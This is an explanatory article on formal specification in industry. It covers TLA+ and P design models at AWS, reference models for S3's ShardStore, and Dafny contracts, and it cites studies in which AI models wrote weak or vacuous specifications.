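# Who writes formal specifications at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and similar firms

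## Formal specifications and the people who could write them

A formal specification describes, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a piece of software must do, so that a tool can check a design or a program against it. Robert Floyd published a method for proving programs correct in 1967, but companies were slow to adopt the idea. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, recall a widespread belief that the training and effort were worthwhile only in fields such as avionics and medical systems. By that year their employer, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, had used formal specifications on ten large systems. Microsoft and the database company MongoDB have also written them for their products.

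A tool can check software against a specification, but not whether the specification describes what people wanted. That depends on how much the writer knew about the system and how well they could express that knowledge in an unfamiliar notation.

### What a specification adds to a document, a test and the code

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a small example of the problem. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want the program to return 1, 2, 3, 4, or they might want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4.

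A design document can repeat the English sentence and leave both readings open. A test fixes the answer for one list (this list must give 1, 3, 4) but not for any other. The code determines the answer for every list, but a reader who sees it keep one of the 2s cannot tell whether the programmer meant it to. A specification covers all lists and is separate from the code. Lahiri's has two clauses: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. The answer 4, 3, 1, 1 still satisfies both clauses, since neither restricts the order of the result or forbids repeats in it.

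Gaps in a prose document are more serious for large systems. Newcombe and colleagues complain that design documents often leave out what happens when part of a system fails, or which steps other processes can interrupt. The code includes every detail, so nobody can take it all in. They wanted the essence of a design in a few hundred precise lines.

Writing a specification is a separate job from verification, which checks that the software meets it. Engineers at these firms have used three forms of specification (design models, reference models and contracts), each with its own kind of check.

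### Design models, safety and liveness

A design model is a formal description of how a system should work, far shorter than the system's code. Its author can check the design before any code exists. Many design models are written in TLA+ or PlusCal. TLA+ is a mathematical language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport created for systems in which many things happen at once. PlusCal is closer to ordinary programming and translates into TLA+. P, a later alternative, represents a system as state machines that exchange messages.

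Whoever writes a design model first lists the properties the system must have, then describes an abstract version of the design and every outside event that can affect it, such as lost messages, disk errors, crashed processes and mistakes by human operators. A model checker then begins at the starting state and tries every possible next step until it has visited every state the model can reach. If a property fails, the tool prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The number of states grows very quickly, so the author usually sets bounds, such as three servers and two requests.

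*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) works through a system small enough to follow by hand. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most *b* of them, and another takes them out. The number of messages in the buffer must never fall below zero or rise above *b*. If *b* is 2, a model checker could confirm this by visiting every state. Lamport proved it for a buffer of any size, using a chain of logical steps that covers all cases at once. He attached a condition to each point in the two programs, then showed that the conditions hold at the start and that no step of either process can make them false.

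The same paper divides the properties of programs into safety and liveness. In the form that most people now learn, from Owicki and Lamport (1982), safety means that nothing bad ever happens and liveness means that something good eventually does. Newcombe and colleagues give examples from cloud storage, where safety includes never losing or corrupting data the system has committed to keep, and liveness includes eventually responding to every request it receives. Both are necessary, because a storage service that refused every request would never lose any data.

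A safety violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite sequence of steps can demonstrate it, but Wayne points out in *safety and liveness* that no finite sequence can break a liveness property, because a message that has not arrived might still arrive. To show a liveness violation, a model checker therefore has to find a way for the system to run forever without responding, typically by looping.

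When a design model passes, no reachable state or run of the bounded model breaks the properties its author listed, but other properties remain unchecked. One AWS model, of a data structure inside a lock manager, did not expose a liveness bug because its author had not checked liveness. Some failures are hard to express as safety or liveness properties. Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, describe systems that stay overloaded, for example because clients keep retrying requests that timed out.

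Verifying a design doesn't establish anything about the code either. Engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the program matches the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer that they don't know.

### Reference models

A reference model is closer to the code because it is a program. It does the same job as the production software as simply as possible, without regard for speed. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes several reference models for a component of S3, Amazon's storage service. The production index, which records where each piece of data sits on disk, is an elaborate structure spread across memory and disk. Its reference model is a hash table, a simple lookup table that most programming languages provide. Together, the component's reference models are about 1% of the size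 of its code.

Differential testing checks the real system against the model. A tool generates a random sequence of operations (store this value under that key, read it back, reboot), applies each one to both, and compares the results. If the results differ, the model, the system or both are wrong, and an engineer has to work out which.

If the model and the code agree, they do so only on the sequences the tool tried. With random keys, a test would almost never read back a key it had stored, so the S3 team steers the tool towards keys already in use. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before each release. More testing does not help with a mistake that the model and the code share, since both then give the same wrong answer. Proving properties of the model itself is a partial remedy. AWS does this for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove properties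 of a model in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and then compare the model with the production code on millions of random inputs.

### Contracts, and a discount of 25 percent

A contract applies to a single piece of code. Its preconditions are what the code may assume about its inputs, and its postconditions are what it must guarantee about its result. Lamport traces both to Floyd's 1967 paper.

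A tool called a prover checks code against its contract. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, turns the code and its contract into one logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. If the solver can show that the formula always holds, the code meets its contract for every input that satisfies the preconditions. Sometimes the solver can't find a proof and the programmer has to supply a hint. In Lean, a person or a program writes the proof, and a small trusted kernel checks each step.

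This is a much stronger result than passing a test, but it covers only what the contract requires. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 14 experienced Dafny users, includes a short method from one of them that shows this limit. The method, applyDiscount, takes a price *x* and a percentage, and returns a result, *res*. Its preconditions are that the price is not negative and that the percentage is between 0 and 100. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative.

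For a price of 80 and a discount of 25 percent, the method's name suggests that it should return 60, the price after the discount. The code instead multiplies 80 by 0.25 and returns 20. Its author may have wanted the amount of the discount, but the contract does not show which was intended, because it would accept 20, 60 or even 5,000.

Mugnier and colleagues show a postcondition that could be added to require that the result not exceed the price when the price is positive and the discount is not zero. This rules out 5,000 but still does not distinguish 20 from 60. Only a clause that gives the formula for the discounted price distinguishes them, and the existing code would then fail.

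| Result for 80 at 25% | Not negative | Also no more than the price | Also equal to *x* × (1 − percent/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 60 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 5,000 | accepted | rejected | rejected |

Dafny at first rejected the method, but for an unrelated reason. The solver had failed to establish that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. With that fact added as a hint, the proof succeeded. This work concerned only the arithmetic, not whether the answer should be 20 or 60. A single ordinary test with 60 as the expected answer would have raised that question immediately.

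There was a clue in the contract. The proof never needs the precondition that the percentage is at most 100, and the developer who supplied the example treats an unused precondition as a sign that the postcondition is too weak. (If the method returned the discounted price, that precondition would be exactly what keeps the result from going negative.)

Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes an AI-written Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Preconditions can also be too strict, excluding inputs that the code should handle. *Spec-Harness*, a 2026 study of AI-written contracts, gives the example of a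 method that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. The method's contract ruled out characters such as "+", so the proof did not apply to them. *Spec-Harness* notes that the prover also accepts a contract with no content.

The extreme case is code with no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for a standard set of short exercises, using a prompt from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. This is unsurprising, since the worked example in the prompt had none either. The accepted programs were verified, but without a postcondition, verification establishes very little about what a program computes.

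### Who could write one

When AI writes both the code and the proof, a prover can check them against the specification without anyone reading either. The specification is then the main place where a person can still state what the software is for. As Lahiri argues, only the user can judge whether a specification is right, so it matters a great deal that its author knows what the user wants.

The engineer who owns a system is the obvious person to write its specification. Newcombe and colleagues were such engineers, and they wrote about designs that were largely their own. Engineers who own the system know what it is for and how it has failed before, but they usually have to learn the notation from scratch. They may also carry a misunderstanding from the code into the specification.

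A formal-methods specialist, by contrast, knows the notation but not the system, and has to reconstruct the intended behaviour from documents, tests, code and conversations with colleagues. Documents are often vague, and a specification taken from the code can reproduce the code's bugs. Engineers can also take over work that specialists began. At S3, specialists built the first checks and the storage engineers later extended them.

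Some authors work at the company only temporarily. The S3 paper has co-authors from universities in Texas, Washington and Zurich, and the programme of POPL (2024), a conference on programming languages, lists the Lean version of Cedar in its student research competition. An intern or academic may bring rare skills, but someone else has to maintain the specification after they leave.

In cryptography, much of the work of writing a formal specification is already done, because a standards body has published a careful description of each algorithm. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company's engineers translate these standards into Lean, following the text so closely that a loop in the standard is also a loop in the Lean version. Since the standards body decides what the algorithm must do, the engineers are responsible for translating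 it accurately.

Someone who writes tests may help write a specification without intending to. A test records what should happen on particular inputs, and a later reader can generalise it into a statement about all inputs. One of the developers whom Mugnier and colleagues interviewed works this way. Generalising is the hard part, because many different rules can fit the same tests.

The remaining candidate is an AI model. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for 500 programming tasks, giving it real problem reports and the code they concerned. About 56% of the specifications passed an audit, but the auditors were also AI models, so the figure is an estimate. The most common fault was that a specification covered only part of the required behaviour. Supplying a correct specification raised the share of tasks the model solved from 85%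 to 95%, but having the model write its own brought no improvement.

An AI model that can see the code may also mistake the code's errors for requirements. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI models wrote for faulty programs. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, 12 specifications let the faulty program pass because they were too weak, and 17 did so because the fault had misled the model.

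## AWS engineers who modelled their own designs in TLA+

Around 2011 Chris Newcombe, an AWS engineer, was dissatisfied with several distributed systems he had designed or reviewed. (A distributed system spreads its work over many computers, any of which may fail.) The systems had a good reputation, but bugs kept turning up. The code included runtime checks on its assumptions, and other mechanisms limited the damage when a check failed. These measures didn't help once a bug had destroyed a customer's data, so Newcombe wanted a way to prevent such bugs.

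Formal methods did not occur to him at first, because of the common view that they worked only on tiny problems. Newcombe and colleagues credit Pamela Zave of AT&T with changing his mind. She had studied Chord, a protocol from MIT that lets a large, shifting group of computers find each other's data by arranging themselves in a ring. Zave (2012), in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, described the protocol in Alloy, a specification language built on sets and relations. She found that no published version could always repair the ring, even given ample time and no further disruption. Earlier work had claimed seven invariants for Chord, meaning conditions that hold at every moment, and according to Zave, in *How to Make Chord Correct*, not one of them is an invariant. (Her paper came out after AWS engineers had started using TLA+, so Newcombe presumably saw the work in an earlier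 form.)

Newcombe tried Alloy on a problem of his own. In *Why Amazon Chose TLA+*, an online discussion of his paper of that name, Newcombe (2014) describes the main algorithm he modelled. It lets a database run many transactions at once and still give the same results as running them one at a time. He checked this property indirectly. His model recorded every read and write, and the tool looked for cycles in the dependencies between transactions, such as A having to come before B, B before C, and C before A. A textbook theorem guarantees that if there are no cycles, a suitable one-at-a-time order exists.

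Alloy could handle this algorithm, but Newcombe found no practical way to represent richer data in it, such as a sequence of nested records. He then came across a TLA+ specification in the appendix of a paper by Lamport on Paxos, an algorithm that lets computers agree on a value even when some of them fail. Engineers at the computer maker DEC had used TLA+ on a processor's memory system. Newcombe rewrote his Alloy model in TLA+ and found the language much more expressive. AWS stopped evaluating alternatives once TLA+ met its requirements.

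He had less success with his colleagues, who had almost no spare time to try a new method unless a problem forced them to.

### DynamoDB and the 35-step bug

AWS launched DynamoDB, a database service, in January 2012. Tim Rath created the part that copies customers' data between data centres and keeps the service running when machines fail. He tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and ran it for long periods on real hardware. He also wrote detailed informal proofs of the design, which exposed several bugs in early versions.

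Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. He ran the model checker on a cluster of ten machines with eight cores each. The model checker found nothing wrong with a small, intricate part of the algorithm. When he checked the wider algorithm, it found that DynamoDB could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest sequence that led to the loss had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. The model checker later found two bugs in other algorithms, both serious.

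Newcombe and colleagues argue that a bug needing 35 steps still matters, because AWS had already seen combinations of events at least as complicated. James Hamilton, previously sceptical of formal methods, endorsed TLA+ in his blog post *Challenges in Designing at Scale* (2014). Rath commented underneath that such multi-step bugs might stay hidden for years on a smaller system but could appear within months or days at AWS's scale. He had found them easy to fix once he could read the sequence of steps, but doubted that any amount of thinking would have uncovered them without the tool.

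That last point is a judgement, since nobody spent the same two weeks on more testing to see what they would find. Rath had also written informal proofs, which he thought took longer than TLA+ and were less reliable. This comparison somewhat favours TLA+, because he wrote the proofs first and so knew the design better when he modelled it.

Hamilton called DynamoDB's core algorithms "provably correct", a stronger claim than the engineers made. Newcombe and colleagues say only that the model checker had covered a large enough instance of the system to give very high confidence.

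After the launch, Rath was designing a feature to move data between data centres, and he added it to the model he already had. The model checker found a subtle bug in the first version of the design, which he fixed easily.

### Selling "exhaustively testable pseudo-code"

With DynamoDB as evidence, Newcombe and Rath could approach the rest of Amazon's engineers. They called their talk "Debugging Designs" because engineers think about debugging far more than verification. They described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They also avoided saying what TLA stands for (Temporal Logic of Actions). Even their published paper contains no TLA+, because they thought the syntax might put readers off.

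The slogan described the work fairly. Engineers wrote something close to pseudo-code, and a tool tried every case within the bounds they had set. The slogan was also right to omit the word "proof", because these engineers were checking models rather than proving theorems.

A team at S3 asked for help immediately after the talk. It had documented a new network algorithm in large, complicated diagrams and was considering writing a Java program to try every possible execution. Instead, Fan Zhang wrote two versions of a specification over a couple of weeks, and found PlusCal easier to work in than TLA+. The model checker found two subtle bugs, and she used it to confirm her fixes. She then tried new features and optimisations in the model, some of which would have introduced further bugs.

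S3's managers then recommended TLA+ to other teams. Engineers on those teams specified two more critical algorithms and a new feature. Zhang, who was still new to TLA+, helped teach them.

Bogdan Munteanu, one of these engineers, began with an algorithm that his team knew to be faulty. The bug had passed several design and code reviews and had surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The team already had a fix that had passed review, so he added it to the model. The same failure still occurred through a different sequence of steps, but a stronger fix passed the model check.

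This is some of the best evidence in the paper because it lets us compare the tool with human review. Experienced people had examined the fix and approved it, knowing exactly which bug it was meant to cure. Munteanu's next specification exposed no bugs but revealed several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation.

### The engineers who taught themselves

Marc Brooker and Michael Deardeuff heard about TLA+ from internal talks and learned it without further help. Brooker describes how he came to it in a 2022 blog post, *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*. He had been working on EBS, the AWS service that provides virtual disks. His code compared four versions of a disk's state (from two storage servers, the customer's machine and the central records) and worked out how to reconcile them. It would work for months, then a network fault would cause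 many strange failures at once, and each fix would break something else.

The team spent a day drawing every state, and the transitions they wanted, on a whiteboard. This simplified the code and removed many bugs, but Brooker still did not know whether the four accounts would always end up in agreement. He tried Alloy, then another model checker called Spin, but never became comfortable with Spin. The following year, while struggling to use Alloy on changes to the way EBS copies data, he happened to attend Newcombe and Rath's talk, and he went on to find three bugs with PlusCal.

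Deardeuff used PlusCal to check a lock-free algorithm, which lets several processes share data without making each other wait. He later used TLA+ to find a critical bug in a new algorithm, one of AWS's most important, and to verify his fix. Newcombe independently specified the same algorithm in a very different style and found the same bug. Newcombe and colleagues infer that the benefits do not depend much on who writes the specification. Their inference rests on only one case, though, and both engineers were committed users of TLA+.

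Newcombe once specified another engineer's design rather than his own. He turned the prose design for a replication system into specifications at two levels of detail, and by the end he understood the system well enough to propose a major change that made writes much faster.

By 2014 engineers usually wrote an ordinary design document first, then translated parts of it into PlusCal or TLA+ step by step. They often learned something important before completing the specification or running the model checker. Newcombe and colleagues found specification significantly less error-prone than the usual way of designing, in which engineers design for the case where nothing fails, then think of things that might go wrong, and stop well before reaching the rarest combinations. When writing a specification, engineers start with what has to go right, and the model checker works through the combinations.

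### Six models and one missed bug

Newcombe and colleagues list six of the models. The line counts leave out comments.

| System | What the model describes | Lines | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 | PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
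| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | TLA+ | 3 bugs, some needing 35 steps |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 | PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | PlusCal | More confidence in the design, but a missed liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Fault-tolerant replication and reconfiguration | 318 | TLA+ | 1 bug, and an aggressive optimisation verified |

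In total, the models exposed ten bugs in the original designs, using about 3,000 lines of specification. The shortest model exposed as many as the longest. Not all ten were new, since the S3 redistribution model matches the account of Munteanu's first specification, and his team already knew about that bug.

Newcombe said in 2014 that the specifications of Amazon's systems were not available outside the company, so outsiders have only the engineers' word for the number and seriousness of the bugs they found. The six models are also only a selection, as AWS had used TLA+ on ten systems when the authors wrote and on 14 by the time the article appeared in print, according to Lamport in *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper*. The authors say that TLA+ added significant value every time, but give no comparable details for the other systems.

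Newcombe and colleagues report a failure for only one of the six designs, the lock-free data structure in the lock manager, which controls which process may use a shared resource. The design had a liveness bug that the model checker missed because nobody had set it to check liveness. The checker could miss such a bug even if the specification contained no errors. They do not explain how the bug was found.

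It is easy to leave out a requirement when a specification is a list of properties. Newcombe wrote in 2015 that every industrial specification he knew of stated correctness as "a bunch of properties". The alternative, called refinement, is to describe a second, much simpler system and show that it allows everything the detailed design does. This leaves less room to forget a requirement, because the simple system describes the permitted behaviour as a whole.

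Newcombe had tried refinement once, to show that another engineer's algorithm implemented a simpler system, and he called the result a "worthless cheat". He had not understood the algorithm well enough to work out how its states corresponded to those of the simpler system, so he added an extra variable to the model to get round the problem. Lamport replied that such variables are sometimes necessary and need not be a cheat. Newcombe still doubted that he could find the correspondence in a reasonable time, even for algorithms he had designed himself, and he asked for more teaching material on refinement. He had started the TLA+ effort at AWS, so other engineers there were unlikely to find refinement easier.

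### Two to three weeks, for the people who tried

According to the paper, engineers "from entry level to Principal" (a senior grade at Amazon) had learned TLA+ from scratch and obtained useful results in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends without any help. This is consistent with the individual accounts, in which Rath, Zhang and Munteanu each spent about two weeks on their specifications.

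The engineers who learned TLA+ had chosen to, or had a problem that ordinary methods had failed to solve. Newcombe and colleagues report no one who tried TLA+ and gave up, and they do not say how many engineers heard the talk but did not try TLA+. The best-known learners already had some relevant experience. Newcombe had written a sizeable Alloy model, and Brooker had used Alloy and Spin and had a doctorate that focused on simulation.

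Brooker says the colleagues he persuaded to use TLA+ already believed that their software was too hard to get right and that testing was not solving the problem. He describes the right attitude as a mixture of hubris, humility and laziness. Engineers need to believe that correct software is possible, doubt that they can write it themselves, and dislike repairing the same fault twice. Some other colleagues thought nobody could get such software right, while others had not yet had enough failures to think they needed help.

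He also warns that TLA+ takes some effort to learn and requires a little logic and set theory. He still dislikes the syntax, and early on he struggled because the printed documentation used mathematical symbols that he had to type in a different form. He once tried unsuccessfully to persuade Lamport to adopt another syntax.

Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, both AWS staff, report in *TLA+ at AWS* (2023) that they found more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repository. They describe a typical pattern in which an engineer with a hard problem hears about TLA+, learns it alone in less than a week, writes a model, repairs the design and moves on. They wrote "survival bias?" next to the point about quick learning, since a search of the repository finds only engineers who got as far as writing a model. Brooker and Desai later reported that many engineers outside the first teams struggled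 to become productive in TLA+, which is part of the reason AWS turned to P.

Independent evidence is limited. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Lerena and colleagues, 2024) notes that knowledge about how people use TLA+ in practice is still scarce. Munteanu, who later moved to Dropbox, coached an engineer there through a first specification. In a 2016 email reproduced in Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, Munteanu says that the engineer needed longer to understand the protocol than to learn TLA+. If that is typical, people who already know a system have done the harder part before they start, and the estimate of two to three weeks is a poor guide for anyone who doesn't know the system.

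TLA+ did not become routine at AWS, despite support from management. By 2014 executives were encouraging teams to write TLA+ specifications for new features and major design changes, and managers were setting aside engineering time for this in their annual plans. In 2023 Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche still called its use there "grassroots and ad hoc". In *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (2024), Brooker listed reaching working engineers among the unsolved problems and wrote that he did not know how AWS might do it.

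### What the models could not tell them

Newcombe and colleagues knew of no tool that could check code as large and complex as theirs against a TLA+ design, but they argued that the models still improved the code. An engineer who writes a model has to find the invariant that makes the design work, and can then add parts of it to the program as assertions, which are checks that run with the code and report when a condition fails. This depends on the engineer's diligence, and later changes to the code can still make it diverge from the model. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche list this divergence among TLA+'s weaknesses, although engineers at other companies have since found ways to test running code against TLA+ models.

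Lasting overload was another problem that the engineers' TLA+ models did not catch. It can start when one server pauses briefly and clients keep retrying their requests. Customers then find the service unusable, but model checking finds no logical error because every step follows the design and the system is still making progress.

An engineer could write a maximum response time into a TLA+ specification as a safety property, but AWS's disks, networks and operating systems do not have guaranteed timing, so the real system could not be guaranteed to meet it. AWS tolerated very short slowdowns but wanted to rule out long ones. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict long slowdowns. By 2025 AWS engineers were studying them by running simulations from existing TLA+ and P models, though Brooker and Desai describe the tools as early-stage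 and the work as expensive.

The method also depends on the designer's judgement, because a model has to leave out most of the real system and the designer has to decide which parts matter. If the designer leaves out a type of failure that causes a bug, the model checker will never find that bug. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, call this judgement "a special skill" that people acquire through "thoughtful practice". Engineers can evidently learn enough in two to three weeks to find serious bugs, but that does not show that they can judge what a model should include.

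The early models also covered problems that suited formal specification. Rules for copying data and surviving failures are hard to get right but fairly easy to state, and they change slowly. Brooker (2024) doubts that formal design work is as useful for software whose users' requirements change quickly or are hard to describe formally, such as websites and pricing rules.

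## Amazon S3: P models and reference models kept by storage engineers

Brooker and Desai think engineers beyond AWS's first teams struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than like the step-by-step programming languages most developers use. They still regard the mathematics as a strength, but AWS also wanted a language programmers would find more approachable.

AWS settled on P. According to P's *Case Studies*, the language began at Microsoft, where the team writing the Windows 8 USB drivers used it to model and check them. AWS has developed it since 2019. P models a system as state machines that send each other messages, much like the services most Amazon developers already build. Teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora and several other AWS products have used it. Brooker and Desai do not report how long engineers take to learn P or how many give up, so this wide use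 is the main evidence that it is easier to learn.

S3's engineers have used P for protocols that run across many computers. For the software on a single storage computer, they keep reference models written in the same language as the product.

### How a P model works

A state machine in P has a set of states, some variables and a queue of incoming messages. It takes the oldest message from the queue and runs the code for that type of message. The code can change variables, send messages to other machines or move the machine to another state. The sender never waits, because each message goes to the end of the receiver's queue.

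Suppose an engineer wants to model a store that holds a single number, with a cache in front of it to speed up reads. A client sends writes to the store and reads to the cache, one at a time. When the store receives a write, it saves the number, acknowledges the write to the client, and then sends the number to the cache. The store and the cache both start at 0. The engineer wants every read to return the number from the last acknowledged write.

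In P, that requirement is a separate machine. It takes no part in the system but sees the messages listed in its first line:

```
spec FreshReads observes eWriteAck, eReadReply {
  var latest: int;
  start state Watching {
    on eWriteAck do (value: int) { latest = value; }
    on eReadReply do (value: int) { assert value == latest; }
  }
}
```

When the store acknowledges a write, FreshReads records the number. When the cache answers a read, FreshReads compares the answer with the recorded number and reports an error if they differ.

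The P checker runs the model repeatedly, varying which machine acts next. Many of these runs pass, but in one the client writes 7, and the store saves it and sends the acknowledgement. The client then reads the number from the cache before the store has sent anything there, and gets 0. FreshReads has recorded 7, so the check fails, and the engineer can trace the steps that led to the failure.

An obvious fix is for the store to send the update to the cache before acknowledging the write. The model now passes, but the real system could still fail. In P, the update joins the cache's queue the moment the store sends it, so it is always ahead of any read that follows the acknowledgement, but on a real network it might arrive late. According to P's documentation, authors have to model lost and reordered messages explicitly. If the engineer adds a machine that can delay messages, the stale read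 reappears. A sturdier fix is for the store to wait until the cache confirms the update before acknowledging the write.

FreshReads is also too strict for a system with two clients. The second client might read 7 from the cache after the update reaches the cache but before the store has acknowledged the write. FreshReads still holds 0 and reports an error, although most definitions of correct storage allow a read to return a value whose write is still under way. The design is fine, so the engineer has to correct the specification.

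A cache that never answered would also satisfy FreshReads, so P's documentation says to always add a liveness property. A passing result covers only the runs that the checker explored.

### Strong consistency in S3

S3 used to have a stale-cache problem of its own. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes the cause. S3 keeps information about each stored object in a separate system with its own cache, which the engineers had designed to keep working when parts of it failed. Very occasionally, a write went through one part of the cache and a later read went to another, so the customer got an old version of the object. This mattered little until customers, who had mainly stored website images and backups, began running large data analyses on S3. Netflix and others wrote software to catch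 the stale results.

To solve the problem, the engineers added a component called a witness, which receives a notice every time an object changes. Before the cache answers a read, it checks with the witness whether its copy is out of date, and if so it fetches the current version. Sending every read past the cache would also have solved the problem, but it would have made S3 slower.

This has to work even when many customers are reading and writing the same object. S3 serves tens of millions of requests a second, according to the post, so something that happens once in a billion requests would happen more than 800 times a day. The post's own figure of several times a day is an understatement.

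The S3 team used ordinary tests, proofs of the caching algorithm, and model checking, first of the design and later of runnable code. According to P's case study, the team modelled all the core protocols in P. Brooker and Desai report that the models exposed several design bugs early and gave the team the confidence to include risky optimisations. None of these accounts lists the bugs or names the engineers who wrote the models.

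According to the post, verification took more work than the implementation. Early TLA+ users at AWS typically spent a couple of weeks on a specification, but they were checking only designs, while the S3 effort also included proofs and checks of running code. AWS released the change to all S3 customers in December 2020.

### Faster commits in Aurora, and production logs checked against P

When a transaction in Aurora, an AWS database, affects data on several machines, the machines have to agree before the database can commit it, and each exchange of messages adds delay. AWS engineers modelled an important Aurora commit protocol in both P and TLA+ and found a way to cut a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half while keeping the same safety properties.

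Brooker and Desai say that teams using formal methods often have stories like this. They suggest that writing a protocol down formally helps engineers understand its structure better, and that normally cautious engineers will try bolder designs when a tool can check them. *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems*, the P project's main page, says that writing the specification can itself remove a large fraction of the bugs. This fits what the early TLA+ users reported, but the page gives no figures.

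Like a TLA+ model, a P model does not by itself ensure that the production code follows it. AWS engineers also modelled the protocol that delivers software updates to small internet-connected devices, and found three bugs in the model. The case study says only that these "pointed to potential issues" in the implementation, so someone still had to examine the code.

In 2023 AWS's P team built PObserve, which reads the logs of a running service and checks whether its behavior conforms to the specification. In the example of the store and the cache, the logs would have to record each acknowledgement and each answer to a read. PObserve could then pass those records to FreshReads, which would report a stale read in the real system just as it did in the model. Engineers can use PObserve in testing and on production logs.

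This is a form of conformance checking. It covers only events that occurred and that the service logged, and on production logs it finds a violation only after it has happened. Mistakes in the specification also make the check wrong. For example, FreshReads would raise false alarms on the logs of any busy store with several clients. Brooker and Desai do not say how many bugs PObserve has found. They argue for it mainly on economic grounds, because a team that has written a specification gets more value from it by using it again after the design is finished.

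### ShardStore and the switch to Rust

S3 keeps its data on storage nodes, which are computers with several hard disks each. In 2021 Amazon was gradually replacing the software on these nodes with ShardStore, whose reference models Bornholt and colleagues describe. ShardStore already held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data. It had over 40,000 lines of code in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many kinds of memory error, and a full-time team was changing it constantly.

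ShardStore was too large to prove completely. One earlier project that verified a storage system needed seven lines of proof for every line of code. At that ratio, ShardStore would have needed about 300,000 lines of proof, which somebody would have had to keep up to date. The team accepted weaker guarantees in exchange for checks that storage engineers could run and extend on their own.

The formal-methods specialists on the project began by writing models in languages they already knew, including Alloy and the language of the Spin model checker. They planned to build tools to compare these models with the Rust code. After discussing long-term maintenance with the storage engineers, they realised they should write the models in Rust instead. This meant giving up some expressive power and the modelling languages' built-in checkers, but the engineers would not have to learn a second language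 or translate between the two.

The specialists later noticed that a reference model can also stand in for the real component in ordinary tests of the surrounding code, because it accepts the same operations. An engineer who adds an operation to the component usually has to add it to the model too, or the tests stop working. So engineers have a practical reason to maintain the specification, whether or not they care about formal methods.

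The specialists wrote a separate model for each component, starting with those whose interfaces had stabilized. A single model of the whole of ShardStore would have been less work, but they think it would have caught fewer bugs, since rare failures are easier to provoke inside one component. Engineers also found it easier to trace a failure in their own component than through the whole system.

### Three checks for one requirement

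Requiring ShardStore to hold the same data as its reference model after every operation would be too strict, because a crash is allowed to lose very recent writes and overlapping operations may have more than one correct result. The specialists therefore split the requirement into three parts.

| Situation | What ShardStore must do | Method | Lines of checking code | Issues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
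| One operation at a time, no crashes | Hold the same data as the model | Random sequences of operations | 4,860 | 5 |
| One operation at a time, with crashes | Keep everything it had reported as saved | Random sequences that include crashes | 2,661 | 5 |
| Overlapping operations, no crashes | Give results that some one-at-a-time order could have produced | Exploring the orders in which steps can happen | 901 | 6 |

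They found no effective automatic way to check overlapping operations and crashes together, so that combination went unchecked.

The crash check uses the object that ShardStore returns for every write, which the caller can use later to find out whether the data is safely on disk. After a simulated crash, the test confirms that all data ShardStore had reported as saved is still readable, unless a later write has replaced it. A second rule requires ShardStore to report every write as saved after a normal shutdown, because otherwise a storage node could pass the crash check by never reporting anything as saved.

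This check caught one bug that involved several coincidences. ShardStore stores data in chunks, each of which begins with a two-byte marker and a random identifier and ends with the same identifier. In the failing test, the last few bytes of a chunk spilled onto a second page of the disk, and a crash destroyed only that page. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk at the start of the second page. Later, a clean-up task scanned the disk for chunks worth keeping. Normally, the first chunk's two identifiers would no longer have matched, which would have revealed the damage. But the lost bytes happened to be the same as the new chunk's marker, so the identifiers still matched and the damaged chunk looked complete. The task skipped past it, missed the new chunk and made the new chunk's data unreadable.

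A developer found this bug while testing a planned change on their own machine, before code review. Nobody had to anticipate the coincidence, because the specification required only that saved data survive.

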